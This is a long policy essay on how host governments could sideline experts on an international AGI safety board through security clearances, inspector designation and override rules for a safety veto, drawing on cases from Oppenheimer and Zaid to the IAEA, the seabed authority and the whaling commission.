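Losing access matters most when the rules count only votes from members who have read the evidence. Suppose five of nine experts favour a training run, four object, and approval requires two-thirds of the votes counted. If the country that hosts the data centre withdraws the clearances of two objectors before they have read the evidence, the run is approved by five votes to two.

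| Objectors who lose access | Votes for and against | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 4 | Run refused | Run refused |
| One | 5 to 3 | Run refused | Run refused |
| Two | 5 to 2 | Run approved | Run refused |

Withdrawing two clearances is enough to reverse the decision under the first rule, even though all nine experts remain in office. The two remaining objectors would also know what had happened to their colleagues. Those who had lost access could complain in public but could go to prison for revealing what was in the reports.

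### What American courts will review

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that repaired nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and a history of drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

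In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not judge whether the Navy was right to deny Thomas Egan a security clearance. The board could check only that the Navy had denied the clearance, that the job required one, and that officials had followed the proper procedure. Justice Blackmun reasoned in the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do, and that people experienced in protecting secrets should make it. He wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that doubtful cases should go against the applicant.

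Egan was about what one law allowed one board to do, but Blackmun added that the president's control over secrets comes mainly from the Constitution. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that the court went beyond the question before it, and that officials now cite the case to claim almost unchecked power. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* also argues that the court was ruling on a statute and went further than it needed to.

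Judges have since mostly avoided reviewing the substance of clearance decisions. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes the case of Nathan Mowery, whom the CIA stopped considering for an assignment after a psychological evaluation. He alleged religious discrimination. Although the CIA said it had never formally refused him a clearance, an appeals court dismissed his claim in 2022 because deciding it would have meant reassessing the CIA's opinion of his reliability. A host government could similarly exclude a safety expert by starting the vetting and never finishing it.

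### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

The White House announced in March 2025 that it was revoking the clearances of nearly 20 people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. That August the director of national intelligence posted 37 more names on social media, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026).

Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list, needed his clearance to work. He had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the agencies withdrew his clearance without assessing him and refused to let him see documents he had filed for his clients. The government's own rules provide for written reasons, a chance to respond and, in some cases, the right to question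 hostile witnesses.

On 23 December 2025 the judge ordered the government to undo this. He accepted that courts cannot review an official's judgement that a particular person is a security risk. But nobody had made such a judgement about Zaid, so the court could ask whether the government was allowed to skip the process to punish him for his clients. Earlier that year, four other judges in the same court had taken a similar view of orders against law firms.

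Zaid got his access back in January 2026, about ten months after he lost it. The order covers only him and that one revocation. The agencies could still revoke his access after an ordinary assessment, and he would then have a much weaker case in court.

This limited protection may not last, because the Department of Justice (2026) is appealing against the law-firm rulings as well as Zaid's. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reports that a government lawyer told the appeals court in May that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when the lawyer Paul Clement discussed a possible appeal to the Supreme Court (Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

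The administration did not stop after losing in the lower court either. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had immediately lost his access for leaking secrets about Air Force One. Kendall had told newspapers that he was worried about how quickly the government was converting a jet donated by Qatar for the president's use. He denies revealing anything classified and plans to sue. Zaid, now his lawyer, told Military Times that the Pentagon had not specified what Kendall had allegedly leaked. An AI expert who said publicly that a training run was going ahead too fast would be in much the same position.

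Courts have been more willing to make agencies follow their own written rules. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the government from firing intelligence officers who had worked on diversity programmes. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* quotes the judges' view that the officers had a right to appeal even when the order to dismiss them came from the top. The case was about jobs, and the government has asked the full court to review it (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

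Judges have also disagreed about whether to accept the government's security reasons in litigation involving AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration (Penton, 2026, *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week*). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models.

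### Oppenheimer's clearance

Zaid won because the government had skipped the process. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost even though he got written charges, a hearing and a further review.

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against the crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the country to renounce the bomb if other countries did the same.

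The commission itself opposed the programme by three votes to two. Truman, who was not bound by either body, announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The scientists could not delay him, so he had no reason to interfere with their clearances.

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission and kept his clearance. By the end of 1953 the commission's chairman was Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had wanted the crash programme. A former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets. In December the commission suspended his clearance and sent him a list of charges. Nearly all concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war. He had admitted lying to security officers in 1943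 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed work on it.

The Oppenheimer hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see, and the FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with them. The three-member panel found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. Two of the three nevertheless recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them. On 29 June the commissioners voted four to one not to restore it. The majority cited defects of character and his associations, and said that his views on the bomb had played no part in the decision.

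Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the Atomic Energy Commission ruled against him. The commission could have got rid of him by waiting, so the decision mattered mainly as a public judgement on him, and other scientists who advised the government could see what happened to him. The politics had changed much more than the facts since 1947, when the commission reviewed his file, already knowing most of the facts behind the charges, and let him keep his clearance.

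In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, US Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to deny him a security clearance. She found that the commission had broken its own rules, but did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

Oppenheimer's is only one case, and his lie in 1943 would have worried any security officer. But it is a bad sign for a safety board with a veto. The government revoked the clearance of an adviser who had already lost the argument, and it would have much more reason to do the same to an expert whose vote was holding up a programme.

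### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

Inspector designation is the step at which a state accepts or refuses a named international inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. Under the agency's standard agreement, the state has 30 days to answer, and the agency can designate only people the state has accepted. The state can also object at any later time without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else.

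If a state's repeated refusals of inspectors impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its board of governors, which considers "appropriate action". The agreement does not specify how many refusals justify a referral.

Under an additional protocol, which many states have also accepted, an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months, so a state can no longer keep someone out by failing to reply.

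The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule with a 30-day limit. A state can object to a designated inspector at any time, but once notified of an inspection, it may not ask to remove anyone from the inspection team. If states accept too few inspectors, the director general can refer the matter to the organisation's Executive Council. A safety board could copy the rule about pending inspections by freezing the list of people who may read a safety case on the day the engineers submit it.

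### Iran since 2023

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, soon after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised it at a meeting of the agency's board. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including experts on uranium enrichment. He called the decision disproportionate but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed it.

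Inspections continued, and Iran still accepted many other inspectors. In 2007 it had barred 38 without stopping the work. The number of inspectors barred may therefore matter less than their experience, because someone who has visited an enrichment plant for ten years notices changes that a newcomer would miss. The damage is hard to measure, since Iran had already stopped applying the additional protocol in 2021 and removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022.

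The limit on repeated refusal had little effect. In June 2024, nine months after Iran's decision, the board of governors called on Iran to reverse it, and Iran did not. That November, Iran offered to consider four additional experienced inspectors, then rejected them.

The dispute over names has hardly mattered since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The agency has had no access to those sites since, and a second war began in February 2026. On 13 November the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, refused any access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met.

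La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that inspectors have been able to visit the Bushehr power station but do not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

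Disputing the designation of inspectors was useful to Iran while it wanted to be seen cooperating. Once it no longer wanted that, it could shut all inspectors out, because the sites are on its territory. The host of an AGI data centre would also be able to dispute designations or shut all inspectors out.

### One host and one set of evaluations

An IAEA inspector whom Iran rejects can still work in Japan or Brazil, but if a consortium has only one data centre, an expert rejected by its host has nowhere else to inspect. The IAEA can also choose replacements from several hundred inspectors, whereas a consortium might have only a few dozen qualified candidates in the world.

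If American law governed the classified evaluations, the US government could decide which board members read them. It could refuse a Dutch expert a clearance before she took office, leave her application pending, revoke her access later or decide that she did not need to see a particular report. The Dutch government could protest, but it could not give her the documents. Courts defer most to officials who have followed the procedure, so a host that did so would be safer from legal challenge than the US government was when it acted against Zaid.

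Putting data centres in several countries would help only if the host's rules stopped applying to documents held outside its territory. NATO normally lets the government that produced a secret control who else may see it. A consortium could apply the same principle to itself if its treaty stated that the consortium, not any member state, owns and classifies its evaluations.

### Spies on the inspection team

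Hosts can reply that espionage is a real danger, as it has been in past shared secret projects. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and he gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

Inspectors have also spied. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had worked under cover of the UN teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq. Gharibabadi therefore had a precedent when he suggested that the agency probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons had worked, though he offered no evidence.

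A rival's intelligence service would try to recruit members of an AGI safety board. The members would be few and easy to identify, and they would know more about the project's weaknesses than most of its engineers. If the host could never exclude anyone, it and the other member states would be taking a serious risk.

Board members do not need everything that a spy would want. To judge most safety cases, experts need test results, descriptions of the safeguards and the chance to question staff, but not a copy of the weights. They could read the documents in a guarded room without phones or laptops. They could still remember what they read, and they would sometimes need to know how the engineers trained the model, but the danger would be much smaller than that of giving a physicist like Fuchs free access to a weapons laboratory.

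Fear of spying also gives the host a reason to exclude an expert who may not be a spy. Security officials who know how an expert votes may treat the expert's foreign cousin as a greater risk after a vote the host dislikes. Because the concern could be real or a pretext, someone other than the host should decide which it is.

### Remedies

A joint clearance authority would prevent any one government from deciding alone who holds a clearance. Each member state could appoint a security official to a panel, and withdrawing a clearance would require a two-thirds vote of the panel. In NATO, each country vets its own citizens and the others rely on the result. For a safety board, this simpler arrangement would only move power over clearances from the host to the expert's own government, which already has the most influence over the expert.

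The main difficulty with a panel is that the host may not be able to share its evidence safely. If its intelligence service learns from an agent in a foreign capital that a board member is passing on secrets, telling eight other governments could get the agent killed. The treaty could let the host suspend a member's access for 14 days without the panel's approval, which would give the service time to find evidence it could share. No checkpoint vote could be held during the suspension, so a host that suspended a member on a pretext would delay its own training run.

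Requiring governments to give reasons and allow an appeal when they revoke a clearance would stop the crudest abuses, such as revocation by social media post. Oppenheimer's hearing shows that these protections can achieve little when one side's lawyers cannot see the files, so board members would need lawyers cleared in advance. They would also need a fast ruling, because a training run may last only weeks, while Oppenheimer's case took about six months and Zaid waited nine months for an interim order.

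The appeal would also have to consider whether the security concern was justified, which American courts refuse to do. Recent appeals court rulings leave room for Congress to change this, so a law implementing the treaty could let an international tribunal with security clearances review the merits. The government might answer that the president's power over secrets comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot give it to foreigners. It is unclear how the Supreme Court would rule.

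If each clearance were fixed for the whole term, officials would have to vet the expert before knowing how he or she would vote. They could not reopen an old file, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the one it had reviewed in 1947. Over a nine-year term, though, members may run into debt, start a relationship or be blackmailed. The joint panel should be able to act on new facts, but not on anything the vetting officials already knew when they approved the expert.

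Cleared alternates would keep seats filled after a real security problem. However, a host that could reject one sceptic after another would end up choosing the member. To prevent this, each expert could name an alternate at the start, and officials would vet both at the same time. If the host then withdrew the expert's clearance, the replacement would probably have similar views. But if only 25 suitable people existed, nine members and nine alternates would use up 18 of them, and twice as many people would know the secrets.

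The last remedy is to treat an expert's loss of access as a failed safety case, just as a missing test report would be. The training run may not start unless both the member and their alternate have been offered the full evidence for, say, 14 days before the vote. This works well against a host that wants the run, since excluding a sceptic would stop it. However, a host that wants the project to fail could block every run by denying access to the evidence.

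The consortium could reduce this pressure by keeping a second copy of the evaluations in a secure room in another member state, under the safety directorate's control. An expert barred from the host's data centre could then still examine the evidence. But the room would give spies a second target, and experts there could not question the engineers or rerun a test in person, so it would be a fallback for the weeks when the data centre was closed to them.

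## Rules for overriding a safety veto

An expert with a secure seat and full access to the evidence can still be overruled if the treaty lets someone else set the veto aside. Treaty drafters can choose from six main kinds of override rule, which differ in who can act, how fast, and what happens if nobody acts. The last difference matters because governments that cannot agree often do nothing.

| Rule | Who can lift the veto | How fast | If nobody acts |
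|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Nobody, unless governments amend the treaty | Months or years | The run stays stopped |
| Suspensive veto | Nobody has to, because the veto runs out | When the fixed period ends | The run restarts, or the board may vote to restart it |
| Supermajority of states | For example, six governments out of nine | Days or weeks | The run stays stopped |
| Unanimity against the veto | All the governments together | Days or weeks, if they agree | The run stays stopped |
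| Heads of government | One leader, or several jointly | Hours | The run stays stopped |
| Published reasons | A minister or the board, after explaining why | Weeks or months | Depends on whether the experts' objection stops work in the meantime |

A treaty can combine these rules. For example, a veto could last 90 days unless two-thirds of the states voted to end it sooner.

### No override, or a veto that runs out

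If nobody can override the experts, a government that is sure they are wrong has to act against the experts themselves, by dismissing them, leaving seats empty or withdrawing clearances. An override gives that government a legal and visible alternative, so it may make the experts' seats safer. The drawback is that governments will use it, perhaps on the run where the veto matters most.

A suspensive veto requires less of governments, because a government that wants the run to go ahead only has to wait. The delay is useful if something changes in the meantime. The engineers might rerun a failed test or repair a safeguard, or other governments might learn of the objection and change their minds.

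The drafters would have to decide whether the experts could veto the same run twice. Experts who could renew a veto on the same grounds could block the run indefinitely, but banning second vetoes would stop them from acting on a fault discovered after the first veto. Allowing a second veto only on new evidence would avoid both problems, though people would argue about what counts as new.

### The seabed rule

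The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Companies and the states that sponsor them submit mining plans to the Authority. Its Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 members, reviews the plans, and a Council of 36 states decides on them.

The United Nations' *A/RES/48/263*, the 1994 resolution containing the agreement that governs these decisions, makes the commission's approval unusually hard to overturn. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four voting chambers. If the Council does not decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

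Three of the chambers have four members each, one for large consumers of the minerals, one for large investors in seabed mining and one for large exporters. Developing states form the fourth. If two of the four investors support a plan, the investors' chamber has no majority against it, so the other 34 states cannot reject the plan even if they all vote to do so.

A refusal by the commission's experts is much easier to override. The Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary rule for important questions, which requires two-thirds of the votes and no majority against it in any chamber. The same rule applies when the commission makes no recommendation, so a refusal does not raise the voting threshold.

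| The commission | What the Council needs to disagree | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends approval | 24 of 36 votes, including a majority in every chamber | The plan is approved after 60 days |
| Recommends refusal | 24 of 36 votes, with no chamber's majority opposed | The plan is not approved |

The table assumes that every state votes. The commission decides by simple majority, so 21 of its 41 experts could recommend a plan that 24 states would struggle to stop.

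If a consortium copied this rule, cautious governments would struggle to stop a run that the experts had approved, while eager governments could fairly easily start one that the experts had refused. To protect a refusal, the drafters would have to reverse the rule, so that the refusal stood unless two-thirds of the states, including a majority in every chamber, voted within 60 days to lift it.

The chambers would be worth copying too. Without them, a two-thirds rule under Forethought's voting shares would let the United States block any override by itself and, if only voting shares counted, also override the experts by itself. Separate chambers for the founders, the other investors and the countries that had invested nothing would prevent this.

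Missing a deadline may not lead to automatic approval. Under the same 1994 agreement, a state can ask the Council to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a mining company, made such a request in 2021. As the deadline approached, the International Seabed Authority's *Co Facilitators Briefing Note* (2023) recorded broad agreement that the Council did not have to approve a plan automatically and could reject it after considering it. Several delegations added that a rejection had to be in good faith and based on the legal criteria.

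Governments are still arguing about approval by silence. In the International Seabed Authority's *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025), the 60-day clause is in square brackets, which normally mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) shows that the mining rules remained unfinished after the Council's July session. A consortium's founders should therefore decide whether silence counts as approval before the first disputed run, while nobody knows whom the answer will help.

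### Reverse consensus

Before 1995, a ruling on a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) now adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless the loser appeals or all members agree to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the winner's agreement, and no ruling has been rejected this way.

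Under reverse consensus, a safety veto stands unless every government wants to lift it. A single government could therefore keep a training run stopped, either out of caution or because its own companies were ahead of the consortium and it wanted the consortium to fail.

This protection depends on disagreement among the governments. A trade dispute always has a winner who wants to keep the ruling, but every government may oppose a safety veto if they have all paid for the model and want to use it. If nine governments decide independently and each has a 60% chance of wanting to override a veto, all nine will agree about 1% of the time, and at least six will agree about 48% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, the figures are 39% and 99%. Real governments influence each other and read the same reports, so they would agree more often.

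Unanimity can also be slow. The International Seabed Authority adopts its mining rules by consensus, which its *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) defines as the absence of any formal objection. The Council's president has 14 days to find out whether anyone will object and three more to set up a conciliation committee, which then has 14 days to report. An override that followed these steps could take 31 days and still fail.

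The WTO also shows that when governments can't easily override rulings, they may obstruct the body that makes them. Under reverse consensus, the United States could not stop other governments from adopting rulings it disliked, so blocking appointments to the Appellate Body was one of the few ways left to prevent such rulings. But the United States also had legal complaints about the body, so reverse consensus was at most part of the reason it blocked appointments.

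### Leaders, ministers and published reasons

Heads of government can act within hours, which is useful if a member is under cyberattack and wants to use a finished model that the experts have refused to release for that purpose. Speed matters much less for approving a training run, because a large run takes weeks or months. The project therefore needs a fast veto more than a fast override.

Giving the decision to leaders would also make clear who was responsible. But leaders have little time to read a safety case and would depend on advisers, some of whom would have been promoting the run for months. Requiring several leaders to agree would at least bring in more than one set of advisers.

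Under American law, if the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety at a nuclear weapons site, its recommendation goes to the President, who decides whether to accept it.

In ordinary cases, the Energy Secretary decides whether to accept or reject a recommendation. He has 45 days to respond, which the board can extend by up to 45 more. If he rejects any part of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and report to four committees of Congress.

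A recommendation does not stop the work while the procedure is under way. The procedure makes refusing safety advice embarrassing, but a Secretary who doesn't mind the embarrassment can carry on as before. The procedure also fails whenever the board has no quorum.

The requirement to give reasons would be much stronger if work could not resume until the reasons were public. A government would then have to publish an explanation in its own name before the run, when others could still object, and the rule would hurt only governments that could not explain themselves. Under a loosely written rule, a government could just cite "national security", so the treaty should require an answer to each of the experts' objections. Where the evidence was secret, the full answer could go to cleared committees in the members' parliaments, and the public could get a shorter version.

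### The whaling commission and its scientists

The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up under a 1946 treaty, does not have to follow the advice of its Scientific Committee. The treaty requires whaling rules to be based on scientific findings but lets the commission decide what that means.

In 1963 a group of scientists advised the International Whaling Commission to cut Antarctic catches sharply. The commission disregarded the advice because the countries that hunted whales did not want to stop. It set a limit of 10,000 "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale or two fin whales, and the fleets could not find enough whales to reach it.

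Thirty years later the commission disregarded advice in the other direction. It had voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and by 1993 its Scientific Committee had developed a way to calculate catches that would not endanger a whale population. The committee recommended the method unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in Kyoto that May. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that he could no longer justify speaking for a committee whose work the commission held in such disregard.

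The commission accepted the method a year later, but wanted rules for inspection and enforcement before using it. Governments never agreed on those rules, so the commission has not used the method to set commercial catches.

Many of the governments that voted this way thought whaling was wrong however many whales there were. That is a legitimate reason to set the advice aside, and a scientific committee has no special authority to reject it. But the governments did not have to state it. A duty to publish reasons would have separated objections to the science from objections to whaling itself.

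Governments on an AGI board would probably resemble the whaling nations of 1963 more than the governments of 1993, because they would be funding the activity that the experts wanted to limit. A rule that made it equally easy to reject advice to slow down or advice to go ahead would therefore mostly help those who wanted to go faster.

### Two treaties designed to halt AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has produced two treaty texts that put technical staff under a council of governments. Both aim to prevent superintelligence and neither sets up a project to build AGI, but their rules on who can undo a technical decision are relevant here.

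*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency with a conference of all member states, a 15-seat Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council, and the other ten members would be elected.

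The Council would oversee the Secretariat and vote on its proposals by majority. It could recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part. The draft lists no grounds for recall, so the Council could remove the Director-General over an unwelcome decision.

If dangerous techniques spread quickly, the agency might need to lower its limits on computing power before the Council could meet. The Director-General may therefore make changes at once "where inaction poses a security risk". These changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and then lapse unless the Council approves them. The Council tries for consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting, so six votes would be enough at the minimum attendance of ten.

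MIRI's second text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps the thirty-day rule but changes who oversees the technical staff. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* suggests it may never have other members. Both governments must agree on every new step the Council takes, and each can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the job of the Secretariat.

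Either government acting alone could therefore cancel the Director-General's decisions, but both would have to agree to dismiss the Director-General.

A medium-sized training run, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either country can prevent it from starting. After it starts, the Coalition Technical Body can order a pause for as long as it thinks necessary. But the American and Chinese governments can each veto the body's decisions, so China could cancel a pause on a Chinese run and the United States could cancel one on an American run. The technical staff's veto would therefore be weakest against the two governments most able to build something dangerous.

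The lapse of an emergency change after 30 days matters less under MIRI's agreement than it would in a consortium. The agreement forbids all training runs above a strict limit, with a few exceptions for safe uses, and that limit returns when the change lapses. A consortium exists to train large models, so training would resume when an emergency stop lapsed. A consortium that borrowed the 30-day rule should therefore reverse it, so that a stop continued unless the states voted to end it. Its rules should also specify whether the Director-General can reissue the same order on day 31, which neither MIRI text does.

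### False alarms

Experts will sometimes stop safe runs, and an override is meant to correct those mistakes. A hypothetical example shows how reliably the people using the override would have to recognise such mistakes.

Suppose a consortium proposes 100 training runs, five of which would end in disaster. The experts flag 80% of the dangerous runs and 20% of the safe ones, so their veto stops four of the five dangerous runs and 19 safe ones. If each stopped safe run causes one delay, the veto is worth having when a disaster is more than 4.75 times as bad as a delay, because the veto prevents four disasters and causes 19 delays.

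The experts would still look bad. Nineteen of their 23 vetoes would be false alarms, and there is about an 8% chance that the first ten would all be false alarms. Nobody could point to the disasters the experts had prevented, because nobody could tell whether a vetoed run would have been dangerous. Governments would probably want to override the experts long before the evidence justified it.

Suppose governments override half of the vetoes without being able to tell which are right. On average, they prevent 9.5 delays and allow two more disasters. This is worthwhile only if a disaster is less than 4.75 times as bad as a delay, in which case the consortium would do better without the veto.

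A second panel that can lift a veto when it thinks the run is safe could do better. If it is as accurate as the first panel and makes its mistakes independently, it would lift 80% of the false alarms but also 20% of the correct vetoes. The table compares the results, with all harms measured in equivalent delays.

| Rule | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs delayed | Cost if a disaster equals 10 delays | Cost if a disaster equals 100 delays |
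|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 5 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Veto, no override | 1 | 19 | 29 | 119 |
| Half of vetoes overridden at random | 3 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 309.5 |
| Second panel can lift a veto | 1.8 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 183.8 |

The second panel helps if a disaster is less than 19 times as bad as a delay. Above that, even a panel as good as the first does more harm by lifting a few correct vetoes than it prevents by lifting mistaken ones. A real second panel would share some of the first panel's blind spots, so it would correct fewer mistakes.

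An override could meet a stricter standard if it were based on new information. If the engineers spent a 90-day suspension running the test that the experts had asked for, the result might distinguish a false alarm from a real danger much better than a second opinion on the old evidence. A vote by governments in the week of the veto would add almost no information, because the delegates would know less about the model than the experts did.

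The veto would be harder to justify if the experts were less accurate. If they flagged half of all runs regardless of danger, they would stop 2.5 dangerous runs and 47.5 safe ones, and the veto would be justified only if a disaster were more than 19 times as bad as a delay. A consortium could estimate how often its experts raise false alarms by including old safety cases, for models that later proved harmless, among those they review, without telling them which are old.

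### Rivals who are not bound

So far this section has treated the harm from each delay as fixed, but a delay does more harm when a competitor keeps working. The Seabed Authority has this problem now. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The United States has never joined the Authority, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, decided in 2025 to apply for permission under American law. The Authority's secretary-general warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that the company said in November 2026 it expected an American decision by mid-December.

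Slow rules were only part of the cause, since the Trump administration wants the minerals for its own reasons. But a company tired of waiting for one regulator has a strong reason to look for another. An AGI consortium's veto would have the same limitation, because it could stop only the consortium's own runs.

How much a delay matters depends on the consortium's lead. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On those figures, a consortium without China would use up its lead after two 90-day delays, and one that included both countries would use it up after about eight. Which countries join may therefore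 matter more than how long the suspension lasts.

A 90-day suspension is long at the current pace of AI progress. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks frontier models can complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At these rates, a rival's models could handle tasks 1.6 to 2 times as long by the end of the suspension. These tests cover only some kinds of work, so they do not show that the rival would gain as much in economic or military power. Companies' own pauses in the summer of 2026 mostly lasted weeks, so a 90-day suspension would be more demanding for a consortium.

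Competition also reduces the number of disasters the veto prevents. In the invented example, suppose there is an even chance that a rival would carry out each dangerous run anyway, with the same result. The veto then prevents two disasters instead of four, and a disaster has to be 9.5 times as bad as a delay to justify it. If the chance is 90%, a disaster has to be 47.5 times as bad. This is the best argument for an override, but it assumes that the rival is close and would make the same mistake. If the rival is close but more careful, the consortium has no reason to take the risk.

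The wartime overestimates of German progress toward an atomic bomb are a warning about who should judge how close a rival is. If the states could end a suspension early because of a rival, they should first need a written assessment from people who neither build the models nor want the training run to go ahead. The experts could read the assessment and reply to it. The length of the suspension should be open to review every year but not during a dispute, since governments could otherwise shorten it whenever it became inconvenient.

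Different decisions can have different override rules. Using a finished model to defend a hospital network under attack is urgent, and the project can withdraw the model afterwards, so a few leaders acting together could reasonably override the experts for a week. A training run can wait for new tests and a two-thirds vote. Sharing the weights can almost always wait and cannot be undone, so a veto on it should have no override, or at most one that needs every government's agreement.

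## Whether a binding expert veto is democratically legitimate

Every override rule assumes that experts may legitimately hold a veto. A voter could object to that even if the experts were always right. A safety board could halt a project that several parliaments had paid for, and with it a new medicine, a defence against cyberattacks or a large part of a country's future income. Voters could not elect or remove its members. The board would also be deciding how much risk to accept, which is a question of values, and an engineer's opinion on that should count for no more than a nurse's.

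### Guardians and bosses

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by a minority that supposedly knows best. His lecture *Las armas nucleares* (1985), drawn from his book on controlling nuclear weapons, treats those weapons as the strongest case for guardianship, because few policies are as complex and none could harm so many people. True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and the will to serve the public instead of themselves.

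Dahl saw no reason to think that the people who ran American nuclear policy had unusual moral understanding. Whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war is a moral question, and years of work on missiles may make someone less sensitive to it. These policymakers' technical judgement had failed too. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics warned, mostly from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile.

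A safety board would not be a guardian in Dahl's full sense, because a parliament can withdraw a power it has delegated, whereas people can take power back from guardians only by revolution. But his book adds a condition that is much harder to meet, which is that people must know enough to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate a decision. Otherwise, he argues in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*, they have given control away. He thought this had happened with nuclear weapons, even though elected politicians were formally in charge. His objection therefore also applies to a board of state delegates who vote on classified reports that their voters will never see.

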